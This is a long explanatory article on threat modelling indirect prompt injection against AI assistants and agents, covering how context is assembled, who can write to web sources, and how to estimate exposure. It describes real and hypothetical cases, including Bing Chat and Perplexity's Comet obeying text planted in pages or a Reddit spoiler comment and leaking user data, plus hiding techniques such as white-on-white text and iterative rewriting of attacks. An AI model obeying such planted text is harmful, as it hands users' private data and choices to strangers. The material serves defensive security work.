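# Who Can Write to What an AI Assistant Reads: Threat Modelling Indirect Prompt Injection

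## What is indirect prompt injection?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants, which are products built on large language models that answer questions or do tasks for a user, often by reading outside material. The attacker writes instructions, called planted instructions, into a web page, an email, a product review or other material that an assistant later reads while working for somebody else. When the attack succeeds, the assistant follows these instructions instead of, or in addition to, its user's request. An agent is an assistant that can also act, for example by clicking, sending messages, running code or paying.

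David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the broader term "prompt injection" to 2022. He uses it for the mistake developers make when they combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

### How an assistant assembles what it reads

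Apart from what it learned in training, a model works only from its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces its next output. The software around the model builds that context piece by piece. Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two hotels is quieter. The context starts with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which describe the assistant's job and its rules. The conversation so far comes next, including the user's question. The model then outputs a request for a web search, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the context, perhaps two hotel pages with a hundred guest reviews between them. This step, in which a system selects outside material and gives it to the model, is called retrieval. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that such applications often assemble their context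 at runtime, depending on the query. The developer who wrote the system prompt therefore can't know what text from strangers will follow it. An agent repeats this process of requesting and receiving material many times in one task, and each result becomes input for the next step.

The model processes all this as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources with different levels of trust end up in that sequence and pass through the same layers of the network. Developers use special markers to label the system prompt, the user's message, and the output of tools. But the model reads the markers along with everything else, and *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that carefully written content can therefore weaken or bypass them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey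 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

The labels are also coarse. In the hotel example, the operator's description of the rooms and the reviews by a hundred guests may all arrive under one label, which identifies the tool that fetched the page. A person looking at the page may easily see who wrote each sentence (its provenance), but most of that information may be missing from what the model receives.

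Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. NIST sees a similar flaw in both attacks, since data and instructions share a channel. David C agrees that the two look alike but disagrees with developers, who tend to conclude that a similar fix must exist. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model can't provide such a guarantee, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

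Developers can train the model to rank its sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system first, then developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower source only where it doesn't conflict with a higher one, and it should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Mini model to follow this ranking, using artificial conversations in which a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break a higher-ranked rule. A short script checks whether the rule held. On one public benchmark of conflicts between developer and user, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. On an internal test of conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 0.86. The trained model also did better on two prompt-injection benchmarks. These gains are worthwhile, but a rule that holds in nine cases out of ten falls far short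 of what a database programmer means by separation, especially when an attacker can keep rewording the text.

The reason the habit fails is less settled. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that models identify a text's role more by how it sounds than by its label. They have some direct evidence from four openly available models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They first put identical passages of ordinary web text under each possible role label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the model. They then gave the models real user messages relabelled as tool output. If the label determined the role the models perceived, the classifier should have put the probability of "user" near zero. Instead,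 it put "user" between 76% and 88%, and "tool" never exceeded 20%.

This confusion was correlated with obedience. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make a test agent send a private file to an outsider. The success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as the user's voice to 70% where it registered most. The study didn't test larger models, and this kind of classifier can detect only certain patterns of internal activity, so it is too early to apply the explanation to every current assistant. Whatever the cause, no developer can yet promise that a model will treat retrieved text purely as information.

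### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. They type instructions to the model, usually to make it break the developer's rules or reveal its system prompt. To do this, they must be able to send prompts to the system, which NIST calls query access.

An indirect injection involves a user, an assistant, a source and an attacker. The user gives the assistant a task, and the assistant reads the source, such as a page, thread, email or file, while doing it. The attacker has put text into the source and may have no other contact with the other three. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to research a holiday. A comment on a listing or review contains hidden instructions that make the assistant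 recommend the wrong place or, worse, give away the user's credit card details. The site's operator may have done nothing more than let visitors comment. Distinguishing the source from the attacker matters because an honest company's page can contain text written by a stranger.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that an agent should give the most authority to instructions from its developer, then to those from the operator who deploys it, then to those from the user, and the least to those from its environment, which includes every page it opens. According to Chu, most agents implicitly trust the environment far more than that. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and considers it the root of every attack in the survey that works through an agent's tools. One person classified the 116 papers, so the claim about every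 such attack deserves some caution, but the diagnosis fits the mechanism above.

A planted instruction can be present in a source and have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. The text may be in the context, and a detector may even flag it, but the model may still carry on with the user's task. Researchers measure how often the attack works by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the assistant followed the planted instruction.

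### The paper that introduced the idea

Until early 2023, researchers mostly assumed that anyone attacking a language model would be its user. Then companies began connecting models to search engines, mailboxes and other programs, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined what would happen if the hostile text came from a source other than the user. The paper named indirect prompt injection and sorted its delivery methods into four groups.

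In passive delivery, the attacker puts text where an assistant is likely to fetch it and waits. Greshake and colleagues give websites and social media posts as examples, and note that an attacker could push a page up the search rankings to make it more likely to be fetched. Code repositories and document collections can also be used this way. Active delivery sends the text to the victim, typically in an email that an assistant will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks the user into giving the text to the assistant, for instance by copying it from a website and pasting it into a chat. The fourth group, hidden injection, is a way of disguising the other three. The attacker conceals the text in an image, encodes it, or plants a short instruction that makes the assistant fetch a longer one from elsewhere. A stranger's post or comment on a public page is passive delivery, whether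 or not it is also hidden.

Some of the demonstrations targeted mock applications that the team built on OpenAI's models, with simulated search, email, address book and memory. In one, a planted email made the assistant forward the same text to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant saved the planted text to its memory and was influenced by it again in a later session.

The other main target was a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show it in a sidebar, where it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments, which browsers don't display, in files on their own computers, then opened the files and chatted with Bing Chat. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans and his work. After he shared a name,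 it urged him to follow a link whose address contained that name. This is exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to an attacker. The planted text had specified the goal but not how to achieve it. In other sessions, Bing Chat produced false summaries, or avoided a particular newspaper and disparaged it when asked.

In these sessions, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts but accepted the same kind of prompt from a page, apparently because Microsoft filtered only what users typed. This difference explains why the indirect route deserved a name of its own.

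The 2023 paper's evidence is limited and partly out of date. It showed that the attack could happen, but it reports no success rates. For good ethical reasons, the team planted nothing in public, so they never tested whether a search would lead anyone to a planted page; in the sidebar test, the page was already open. With GitHub's code-completion tool, the attack was much less effective when the planted text was inside a larger project. Models have also changed since then. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as simple as adding direct orders to a Wikipedia article, which models would often follow. The company reports that newer models are less vulnerable to this and that attackers have turned to text that resembles the social engineering used on people. The 2023 paper's account of how text reaches a model, including through channels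 that nobody thought of as input, still applies.

### Two older attacks that resemble it

OpenAI favours a comparison with phishing, likening planted instructions to emails that trick people into giving away sensitive information. In a note on hardening its Atlas browser, it expects a long contest like the one against online scams. Both attacks rely on persuasive text, but a phishing victim sees the message and has a chance to distrust it, whereas the user of a hijacked assistant may never see the planted words. Cross-site scripting is closer in this respect. An attacker submits program code to a site that accepts text from visitors, for example through a comment form, and later visitors' browsers run it. As in indirect prompt injection, a trusted program reads what a stranger wrote, and someone else is harmed. But browsers treat code and text differently, as David C observes, and the defences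 enforce that difference, so a properly built site can display a visitor's code without any browser running it. Text addressed to a language model cannot be made harmless in this way, because the model must read it even to summarise it. Scripts are also far more predictable than prompt injections; one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in 50% of tests, according to OpenAI.

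David C prefers a third analogy, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so he would rather limit what the system can do than rely on keeping malicious text away from it.

### What the attacker needs

An indirect attacker needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify pages or documents that the model will take in. A plainer name is write access, meaning the ability to put text into a data source by any route, with or without an account. The attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant, the user's password or a flaw in the company's servers. In a later demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser, a Reddit comment was enough.

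An attacker can succeed with very little access. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the attacker is a seller who can write only material about his own product. He can't see the user's data, change the published facts about any product or touch the assistant's settings. The assistant, running on GPT-5, had to help users, played by other language models, choose among three options. When the seller's material contained planted instructions, the simulated users approved his product more often in every combination tested, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three agent environments. The seller knew nothing about the users and wrote generic instructions, but the assistant matched the product to each person's needs using private notes it was entitled to read. Simulated users are a weak guide to what real customers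 would buy, and the product was always a plausible choice, but the result is still informative about how little access an attacker can need.

Write access alone doesn't do damage. OpenAI analyses attacks as a combination of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The attacker only has to obtain the source, because the user or developer has already given the assistant the sink for good reasons. A company can therefore control who logs in to its assistant and still leave it open to attack by anyone who can post a hotel review, if the assistant reads hotel reviews.

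## How do you map who can write to what an assistant reads?

In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports on several agents it assessed over six months. The most common failure was a lack of control over who could reach the agent. The people who can write to an assistant's sources are harder to list than its users, since they may never log in to it. A security team can find them by listing the sources the assistant reads and then the people who can write to each one. For each writer, the team records what they control and what the assistant can do after reading their text.

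In a hypothetical example, a user asks a shopping assistant for a quiet kettle under £40. It searches an online marketplace, opens product pages, reads customer reviews and looks for a forum thread about kettles. It also searches the user's email for an old receipt, in case the last kettle is still under warranty. The assistant can pay with a stored card and send email.

### Listing the sources

A diagram of the system is a good place to start. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, bases its guide to threats against agents on a diagram of a typical agent. Every arrow leading into the model in such a diagram is a source. OWASP's *General controls* also lists "augmentation data" among the things to protect. This is material, such as documents, that software automatically inserts into the model's input. Teams easily miss it because nobody typed or chose it by hand.

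A single product page may give the assistant a title, a description, a seller's name, shoppers' questions, image captions and metadata (text written for software, such as the summary a search engine displays). Whether the metadata reaches the model depends on how the fetching tool converts the page. The surest way to find out is to record the full context during a few real tasks and read it. Tool outputs need to be checked in the same way. A list of search results, for example, contains titles and extracts from pages the assistant never opens.

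Stored memory is an awkward case because the assistant writes it. If the assistant saved a note after reading a forum thread last month, anyone who posted in the thread may have influenced the note. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that one application could save planted text into a memory that other applications share. According to Chu, this is hard to spot because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, the later use looks like an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both. The attacker may not need direct access to the memory. MINJA, an attack in Chu's survey, used only queries to the agent and injected its entries 98.2% of the time. The people who can write to a memory therefore include everyone whose text the assistant has read since the memory was last cleared, as well as any other users who share that memory.

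The list can't always be complete. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* ranks systems by how freely the model chooses its next step. If the steps always run in the same order, a designer can trace every route by which outside text might enter. If the model chooses which tools to call, and can loop back and revise its plan, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. The shopping assistant works this way, so nobody can list every page it will open, but its developer can still list every tool and the kinds of text each one returns. A tool that can open any web page has to count as a source that anyone can write to.

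### Listing the writers

Five classes of writer cover most cases. They run from the least demanding kind of access to the most demanding:

- An anonymous visitor needs no account. They can fill in an open comment box, or send an email to an address they know.
- A registered user needs an account, which on many sites takes only an email address. Most forum posters and reviewers belong here.
- A listed contributor has a recognised role on the site, such as a seller with products or an employer with a job advert. The site may check their identity or charge them.
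- A site operator runs the site and publishes its own text and metadata, known as first-party content.
- An intruder has no permission to write and must steal a password or exploit a flaw.

Text from the site's visitors and members, including its sellers, is user-generated content. The order reflects effort, not honesty. It also assumes an established site, because anyone can become the operator of a new one, although they then have to get an assistant to visit it. Accounts differ widely in price, so one source may be much harder to write to than another with the same class of writer.

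One page usually has several of these writers. The kettle's page might contain the marketplace's delivery terms, a seller's description, reviews by 200 customers and questions from people who never bought the kettle. The marketplace earned its reputation through its own conduct, so that reputation is weak evidence about a reviewer, who may have opened an account this morning. A list of approved websites lets in both the review and the delivery terms, because they come from the same web address. The map therefore needs a separate row for each part of a page that has a different class of writer.

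An assistant that searches a company's internal documents often searches a copy of them in a retrieval store, a database built for this purpose. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) reports that such copies often fail to reproduce the originals' read permissions, or lag behind when those permissions change. Write permissions are worth checking too, because someone who can't edit the original document may be able to add text to the database directly.

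### Recording what each writer controls and what the assistant can do

Two people with the same kind of account may have very different opportunities to plant an instruction, depending on the length, formatting and placement of the text they can write. A product title leaves less room than a description does, although a short instruction can send the assistant to a longer one elsewhere. The formatting allowed determines whether a writer can add links, images or text that a human visitor won't see. The assistant is also more likely to read text near the top of a page than text on the ninth page of reviews, which it may never open.

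Later edits are easy to forget. If the site lets people edit their posts, a harmless review can become hostile after a moderator has approved it. An assistant that reads the live page sees the edit immediately. One that reads a stored copy won't see it until the copy is updated, but may keep reading a planted instruction weeks after the site deleted it.

The remaining step is to list what the assistant can do. NVIDIA treats an action as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, or if it changes a physical system, such as a thermostat. If the assistant has no tools of this kind, the main risk is misinformation. Private data needs its own entry, and so does every route by which data could leave. Displaying an image can be such a route, even though it doesn't look like an action, and NVIDIA's red team still finds applications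 that display any image the model links to. The user's browser loads the image without the user clicking anything, and the link's address can carry private data to whoever runs the server it points to.

For the shopping assistant, the results might look like this:

| Text the assistant reads | Least demanding writer | What that writer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace's own text and metadata | Site operator | Everything on the page, at any time |
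| Product title and description | Listed contributor (the seller) | Long text with some formatting; edits at any time |
| Customer reviews | Registered user | A few hundred words without formatting; other shoppers' votes decide the position |
| Forum thread | Registered user | Long posts with links; edits for a day after posting |
| User's email | Anonymous sender who knows the address | Long text with full formatting; no edits after sending |

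The table has no column for what the assistant can do because the entry would be the same in every row. All five texts end up in one context, and the assistant has access to the card and the mailbox regardless of which text it read last.

### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba, who worked on military computer security at the American research organisation MITRE, proposed a rule for a similar situation in the 1970s. His integrity model gives every program and file a level of trustworthiness. Under its low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to the level of that file, and from then on it can change only things at or below that level. Applied to an assistant, the rule makes a context only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in it:

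trust(context) = min(trust(text 1), trust(text 2), …, trust(text n))

Suppose the developer gives the marketplace's own text a 4, the seller's description a 3, reviews and forum posts a 2, and email from strangers a 1. The context falls to 3 when the assistant reads the description and to 2 when it reads the reviews. It falls to 1 when the search for a receipt brings up a stranger's email, and is still at 1 when the assistant reaches the checkout.

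The rule takes a minimum because the model may follow an instruction that only one reviewer wrote, so an average would mislead. Ninety-nine honest reviews can offset a dishonest one in a star rating, but the dishonest review's text stays in the model's context.

NVIDIA recommends much the same approach, which it calls taint tracing. The software marks a task as soon as untrusted data enters it, then treats every later model output and tool action as untrusted too. So if one model summarizes the reviews and another reads only the summary, the second model's context is still no more trustworthy than the reviews.

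The drawback is that the rule rates almost everything as low-trust. An assistant that reads public forums will spend most of its time near the bottom of the scale, just as programs in Biba's model could only move down as they read. A low level means that a stranger could be influencing the assistant, not that anyone is or that the assistant would obey. The rule can therefore support decisions about permissions, such as whether to allow a payment after the assistant reads a review, but it can't help a developer decide which of five low-trust sources to deal with first.

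### Estimating exposure

To rank the sources, the team needs a rough estimate of the harm to expect from each one:

exposure = chance of placement × chance of being read × chance of being obeyed × loss

This extends the usual practice in risk analysis of estimating likelihood and impact, as OWASP's AI Exchange does. Splitting the likelihood into three is useful because different people can reduce each part. The site can make placement harder, the designers of search and retrieval affect what the assistant reads, and the model's developer can train it to ignore planted instructions. Each chance depends on the one before it, so the chance of being read, for example, is the chance that the assistant reads an instruction that has already been planted.

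The assistant and the figures below are fictional. "Placed" is the chance that the source contains a planted instruction when a user asks for a kettle. The chance that the assistant obeys a planted instruction is 2% in every row, to keep the arithmetic simple. A successful attack costs the user £20, the price of a bad purchase, when the mailbox is disconnected. Connecting the mailbox raises the cost to £500, because the attacker can also obtain private messages. Exposure is in pounds per million shopping tasks.

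| Text | Placed | Read | Obeyed | Exposure without mailbox | Exposure with mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace's own text | 0.001% | 90% | 2% | £4 | £90 |
| Product description | 0.1% | 90% | 2% | £360 | £9,000 |
| Customer reviews | 1% | 30% | 2% | £1,200 | £30,000 |
| Forum thread | 2% | 10% | 2% | £800 | £20,000 |
| User's email | 0.5% | 50% | 2% | not read | £25,000 |
| Total | | | | £2,364 | £84,090 |

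Connecting the mailbox multiplies the total by about 36. Strangers' emails, a new source, account for £25,000 of the increase. The other £56,726, more than two thirds, comes from sources the assistant already read. Reviewers have no more write access than before, but the assistant can now cause a larger loss by obeying one of them. A team that assessed each source separately would probably give reviews a loss of £20 and email a loss of £500, and would miss most of the change.

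### How repetition adds up

A chance of 1% sounds small to a single user. It looks different to an attacker whose text thousands of assistants may read. If each reading has a chance p of success, it fails with a chance of 1 − p, and n independent readings all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 readings, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. Over those 1,000 readings, the attacker can expect about ten successes. A low attack success rate is therefore less reassuring for a popular page than for a document that one person opens once.

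The formula assumes that the readings are independent, which they rarely are. Many assistants run on the same model, and a text that fails once with that model may fail almost every time. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a planted instruction works on every reading and a 99% chance that it never works. The chance of at least one success then stays at 1%, however many assistants read it. Across many such instructions, successes still average ten per thousand readings, but they all come from the 1% that work.

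Attackers can raise their success rate by changing the text after each failure. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this with a language model that received a diagnosis of each failed attempt and rewrote the text. Against an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack success rate was 32.9% for the fixed texts supplied with a standard benchmark and 47.8% for the refined ones. A value of p taken from a test with fixed wording may therefore be too low for a persistent attacker.

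### Where the product misleads

Obedience and loss also depend on each other. Suppose that a request to favour one brand of kettle works in 20% of readings and costs the user £10, while a request to forward private emails works in 1% and costs £500. The expected losses are £2 and £5 per reading. Multiplying the highest success rate by the highest loss gives £100, which is far too high because neither request has both. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of dependence. Their refined texts worked more often in simulated banking and workplace chat than in travel booking, probably, they think, because the planted requests in banking and chat looked more like ordinary ones. It is safer to calculate the exposure separately for each thing an attacker might want.

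A more serious problem is that attackers choose where to plant instructions. The placement column assumes that planted instructions appear at some average rate whatever anyone does about them. If the marketplace made planting in reviews impossible, the table suggests that the team would save £30,000. But those attackers might move to the forum, where each extra percentage point of placement adds £10,000. If all of them moved, the saving would shrink to £20,000.

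A determined attacker also ranks the sources differently. Placement is no longer a matter of chance for him, so he compares the expected loss per task once the text is in place. This is £9 for the product description, £5 for email, £3 for a review and £1 for a forum post. The product description came fourth out of five in the table, yet it is the best choice for anyone willing to become a seller. A careful team would therefore calculate both rankings, using the table for opportunists who post widely and the second ranking for attackers who target this particular assistant.

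Even then, each of the four estimates may be ten times too high or too low, so their product is also imprecise. It is useful for comparing sources and for showing which assumption matters most, but it is too rough to rely on as an absolute figure.

### What published guidance asks

The guidance closest to this method comes from NVIDIA's red team, which lists broad write access to retrieval stores as one of the serious weaknesses it commonly sees. In its example, an assistant searches a user's email, so anyone who knows this can send a message and have its content included in the results. A separate NVIDIA post demonstrates the effect with a database of book preferences, where text inserted by an attacker overrode the genuine entries and made the model return a title the attacker chose.

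The red team also proposes dividing sources by author. An assistant could exclude email from outside the company or search it separately. For shared documents, users could choose to include only their own files, files by people in their organisation, or all files. The team admits that restricting write access is difficult, because that access is often part of what makes the product useful. For example, an assistant can't summarise a day's email without reading what strangers sent.

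OWASP's recommendations divide the material differently, by how it arrived. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to isolate and label untrusted content. The article's examples are files submitted by users, text collected from websites and data from third parties. A newspaper article and the comments beneath it would both count as text from a website, although the article had an editor and the comments may not have been checked at all. Labelling both as untrusted is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer keep the article and leave out the comments.

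The placement column is hard to estimate, and incident records are a weak basis for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports on the latest edition of OWASP's list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people were trying.

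OWASP's design advice avoids part of the difficulty. Like David C, OWASP would limit what the system can do, because it assumes that planted text will eventually get past the model's defences. In the exposure calculation, this means setting the chance that the assistant obeys planted text to 100% and asking whether the result is tolerable. For the shopping assistant with a mailbox, total exposure would rise fiftyfold, to about £4.20 per task.

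NIST's material is more general. Its glossary entry for *prompt injection* has only two levels of trust, untrusted input and the prompt of a "higher-trust party such as the application designer". Its taxonomy of attacks adds the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One of those capabilities, resource control, covers a person who can add a comment to a page as well as the person who owns the site. Chu's six classes of actor, from the developer down to the "environment", are similarly broad, and almost every writer in the shopping example belongs to the last class. Both schemes help to explain why an assistant should distrust a web page, but a developer needs finer distinctions to decide which parts of the page to show the assistant.

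### What recent papers let the attacker do

Experiments also make assumptions about write access that affect which row of a map their results can inform. Chen and colleagues define an attacker who controls one external source, such as a web page or the body of an email, and replaces its content with the planted text. He can't see the user's request or the system prompt, but he may watch the agent's visible actions and adjust his next attempt. This is a reasonable model of a hostile site operator who can test his text on a similar agent. A marketplace reviewer has much less access, since she adds one item among a hundred, can't delete the others, and normally never learns what an assistant did after reading hers.

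Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tests a defence for agents against an attacker who can control content only through the agent's tool results. In his main example, the planted instruction sits inside an otherwise legitimate email record, which is closer to what an ordinary sender can do. His attacker is otherwise very strong, and in the hardest test knows the model's internal parameters and the defence's exact settings. Testing against such an attacker is a fair way to look for a defence's limits, but the typical person who sends a hostile email is not like this.

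Russinovich also excludes cases where the user tells the assistant to follow the instructions in a document, since obeying them is then arguably correct. Such a document deserves particular attention on a map of write access, because everyone who can edit it can direct the assistant with the user's permission. The seller in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had narrow write access, since he could write only about his own product. He is a listed contributor, and those results fit the product-description row fairly well.

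A success rate measured when an attacker controls a whole source may not apply when the attacker controls only a single comment. The genuine text around the comment might draw the model's attention away from the planted instruction, or it might make the instruction look more credible. A team that copies such a rate into the row for customer reviews is assuming that each reviewer controls the whole source, as a site operator does.

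## Where on the public web can a stranger write?

Strangers can influence more of a public page than the text in its comments. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) defines a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display different content. By this strict test, the time next to a forum post is user-generated, because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. The poster's display name also counts, as do vote totals and the order of replies if votes decide it. An attacker can do little with a timestamp, but a display name can hold a few words of their choice and appears beside everything they post.

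### Eight kinds of page

The table shows typical rules on large sites. Platforms change their rules often, so a security team should check the current rules for the sites its assistant reads.

| Where | Account needed? | Text and formatting | Later edits | Who moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social posts and replies | Almost always | A few hundred characters to many pages; links and images; Reddit adds headings, lists and spoiler tags | Reddit allows them, except to titles; X limits them to paying users for a short time | The platform, plus volunteers on Reddit |
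| Profile biographies | Yes | A line or two, longer on LinkedIn; mostly plain text | At any time | The platform, often after a complaint |
| Comments under articles | Often; a WordPress blog by default asks only for a name and email address | Several paragraphs; links and a few simple styles | Varies; usually none without an account | The site's owner or staff |
| Comments under videos | Yes | Several paragraphs; very little formatting | YouTube allows them | The channel's owner and the platform's filters |
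| Product reviews | Usually, and sometimes a purchase | Several paragraphs, mostly plain; often photos | Often | The shop or a review company |
| Question-and-answer sites | Usually | Long text with links, lists and blocks of code | By the author, and on Stack Overflow by other users too | Experienced users and elected moderators |
| Wikis | Not for most Wikipedia articles | Any length; rich formatting | By almost anyone, including to other people's text | Volunteers |
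| Job and marketplace listings | Yes, sometimes with an identity check or fee | Long descriptions; eBay accepts basic HTML | Usually, while the listing is live | The platform |

Wikis give a stranger the most freedom. An editor on Wikipedia can rewrite other people's sentences and add new ones anywhere in an article, and no author's name appears beside them. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change, but an assistant that reads only the article doesn't see it. Listings also give a stranger a lot of freedom, because the seller or employer writes most of the page's main text.

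None of this takes special skill or permission. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) assumes an attacker who comments on a Reddit thread, edits a Wikipedia article or posts in a community forum, and notes that these platforms accept such contributions from ordinary users. Moderation is a weaker barrier than the last column may suggest. Much of it happens after publication, so an assistant can read a planted instruction before anyone removes it. Users can report only what they notice.

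Strangers' text also appears on pages that seem to be entirely the operator's work. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, mention social media feeds, guest blog posts, contact forms and support threads as other ways for such text to get in. If a company's home page displays recent social media posts about its products, anyone with an account on that social network can add text to the home page without having an account with the company.

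### What an operator can do that a commenter can't

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker: the owner of a website, who can change anything on it, and a malicious user, who can only post what the site accepts. It treats someone who has broken into the site as an owner.

A page's owner also controls parts of it that visitors never see. The server sends HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information, before the page itself. Besides metadata, the page may contain structured data, which describes its contents to search engines in a fixed format. Its styling sets the size, colour and position of the text, and whether the browser displays it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions to AI systems in headers, metadata and structured data, and in text hidden by styling.

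A commenter normally can't use any of these, because a properly built site removes scripts and most markup from comments. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, limits its indirect attacker in a similar way. The attacker may write reviews, influence the ratings attached to them and supply a seller's product metadata, but may not alter the shop's servers, its payment system or the assistant's instructions.

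The difference affects which experiments are relevant to a comment section. Liu and colleagues classify six published attacks. Three need an owner, because they add pop-ups, insert a nearly transparent element or change the page's raw pixels. Two need only a user, who posts text or uploads a doctored product photo. The sixth uses pop-ups, emails or messages, depending on the page. Their table assigns it to a user, but their text assigns it to an owner. The slip is understandable, because anyone can send a message but only an owner can add a pop-up.

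The two overlap somewhat, because sites build some of their own text from what users write. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) shows a test forum post as an agent receives it. The title the poster wrote appears in the page's title, a heading, a link and the page's address. So a user who can't edit the metadata can still choose some of the words in it. This is a problem for defences that treat such places as safe. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* treats the browser's address bar as safe, partly because the task starts on a page the user chose. If that page is a forum thread, its address may already contain a few words written by a stranger.

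Hiding text is also harder for a commenter than for a site's owner. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib note that attackers can use white text on a white background or HTML comments on sites they control. On other people's sites, attackers have only the features the platform offers to everyone. In 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. They put the instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet's assistant read the covered text and obeyed it. It finished by replying to the comment with the user's email address and a one-time password, which the attacker could collect by returning to the thread.

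Many sites also collapse long reply chains or unpopular replies. Even without such features, a commenter can post where few people are likely to notice and report the text, such as in an old thread, though an assistant may not reach it either.

A commenter's advantage over the operator of an unknown site is that they can choose a page that people and assistants already read.

### From the comment box to the context

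Suppose Sam reviews a kettle on a marketplace and another customer's assistant later reads the page. The assistant's software may open the page in a browser, download its HTML or request the data through an API. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) treats text from commenters, reviewers, forum users, sellers and advertisers as untrusted whether it arrives through a displayed page or an API. This is sensible because Sam still wrote the review, even if an API delivers it in a cleaner form.

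A page's content may reach the model even if the user doesn't ask for a summary. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib found that the Fellou browser sent a site's content to its model when the user had only asked it to open the site.

Next, the software extracts the text. In the HTML, several cues usually show that a passage comes from a customer. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gives three examples: a heading that reads "Reviews", a label for screen readers and a developer's internal name for the box around each review. A plain-text extractor removes the box, its name and often the label. The heading may survive as a word on its own line, which shows where the reviews begin but not where they end.

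On the kettle's page, the shop's returns policy might follow Sam's review. After extraction, the model could receive "Reviews", "Sam", "The handle gets hot" and "Free returns within 30 days" as four consecutive lines. Nothing in them shows whether the shop or Sam wrote the last one. Sam could exploit this by ending his review with a sentence that sounds like the shop wrote it.

Extraction can also expose hidden text to the model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions and sent his own assistant to read it. The extractor dropped an HTML comment and an image's alternative text (a description for people who can't see it). It kept the other four, including white text on white, a block that browsers don't display and an element one pixel in size. In the extracted text, these looked the same as the collection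 days. The assistant recognised all four as untrusted and ignored them in three runs, but this was one person's test of one system. Saxton controlled the page as its operator, but a commenter could do the equivalent with a spoiler or collapsed reply that the extractor outputs as ordinary text.

Finally, the software joins the text to the user's request. According to Chaikin and Sahib's first post, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Even a label marking text as tool output would apply to both Sam's words and the shop's. Iqbal (2026) observes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text by this stage.

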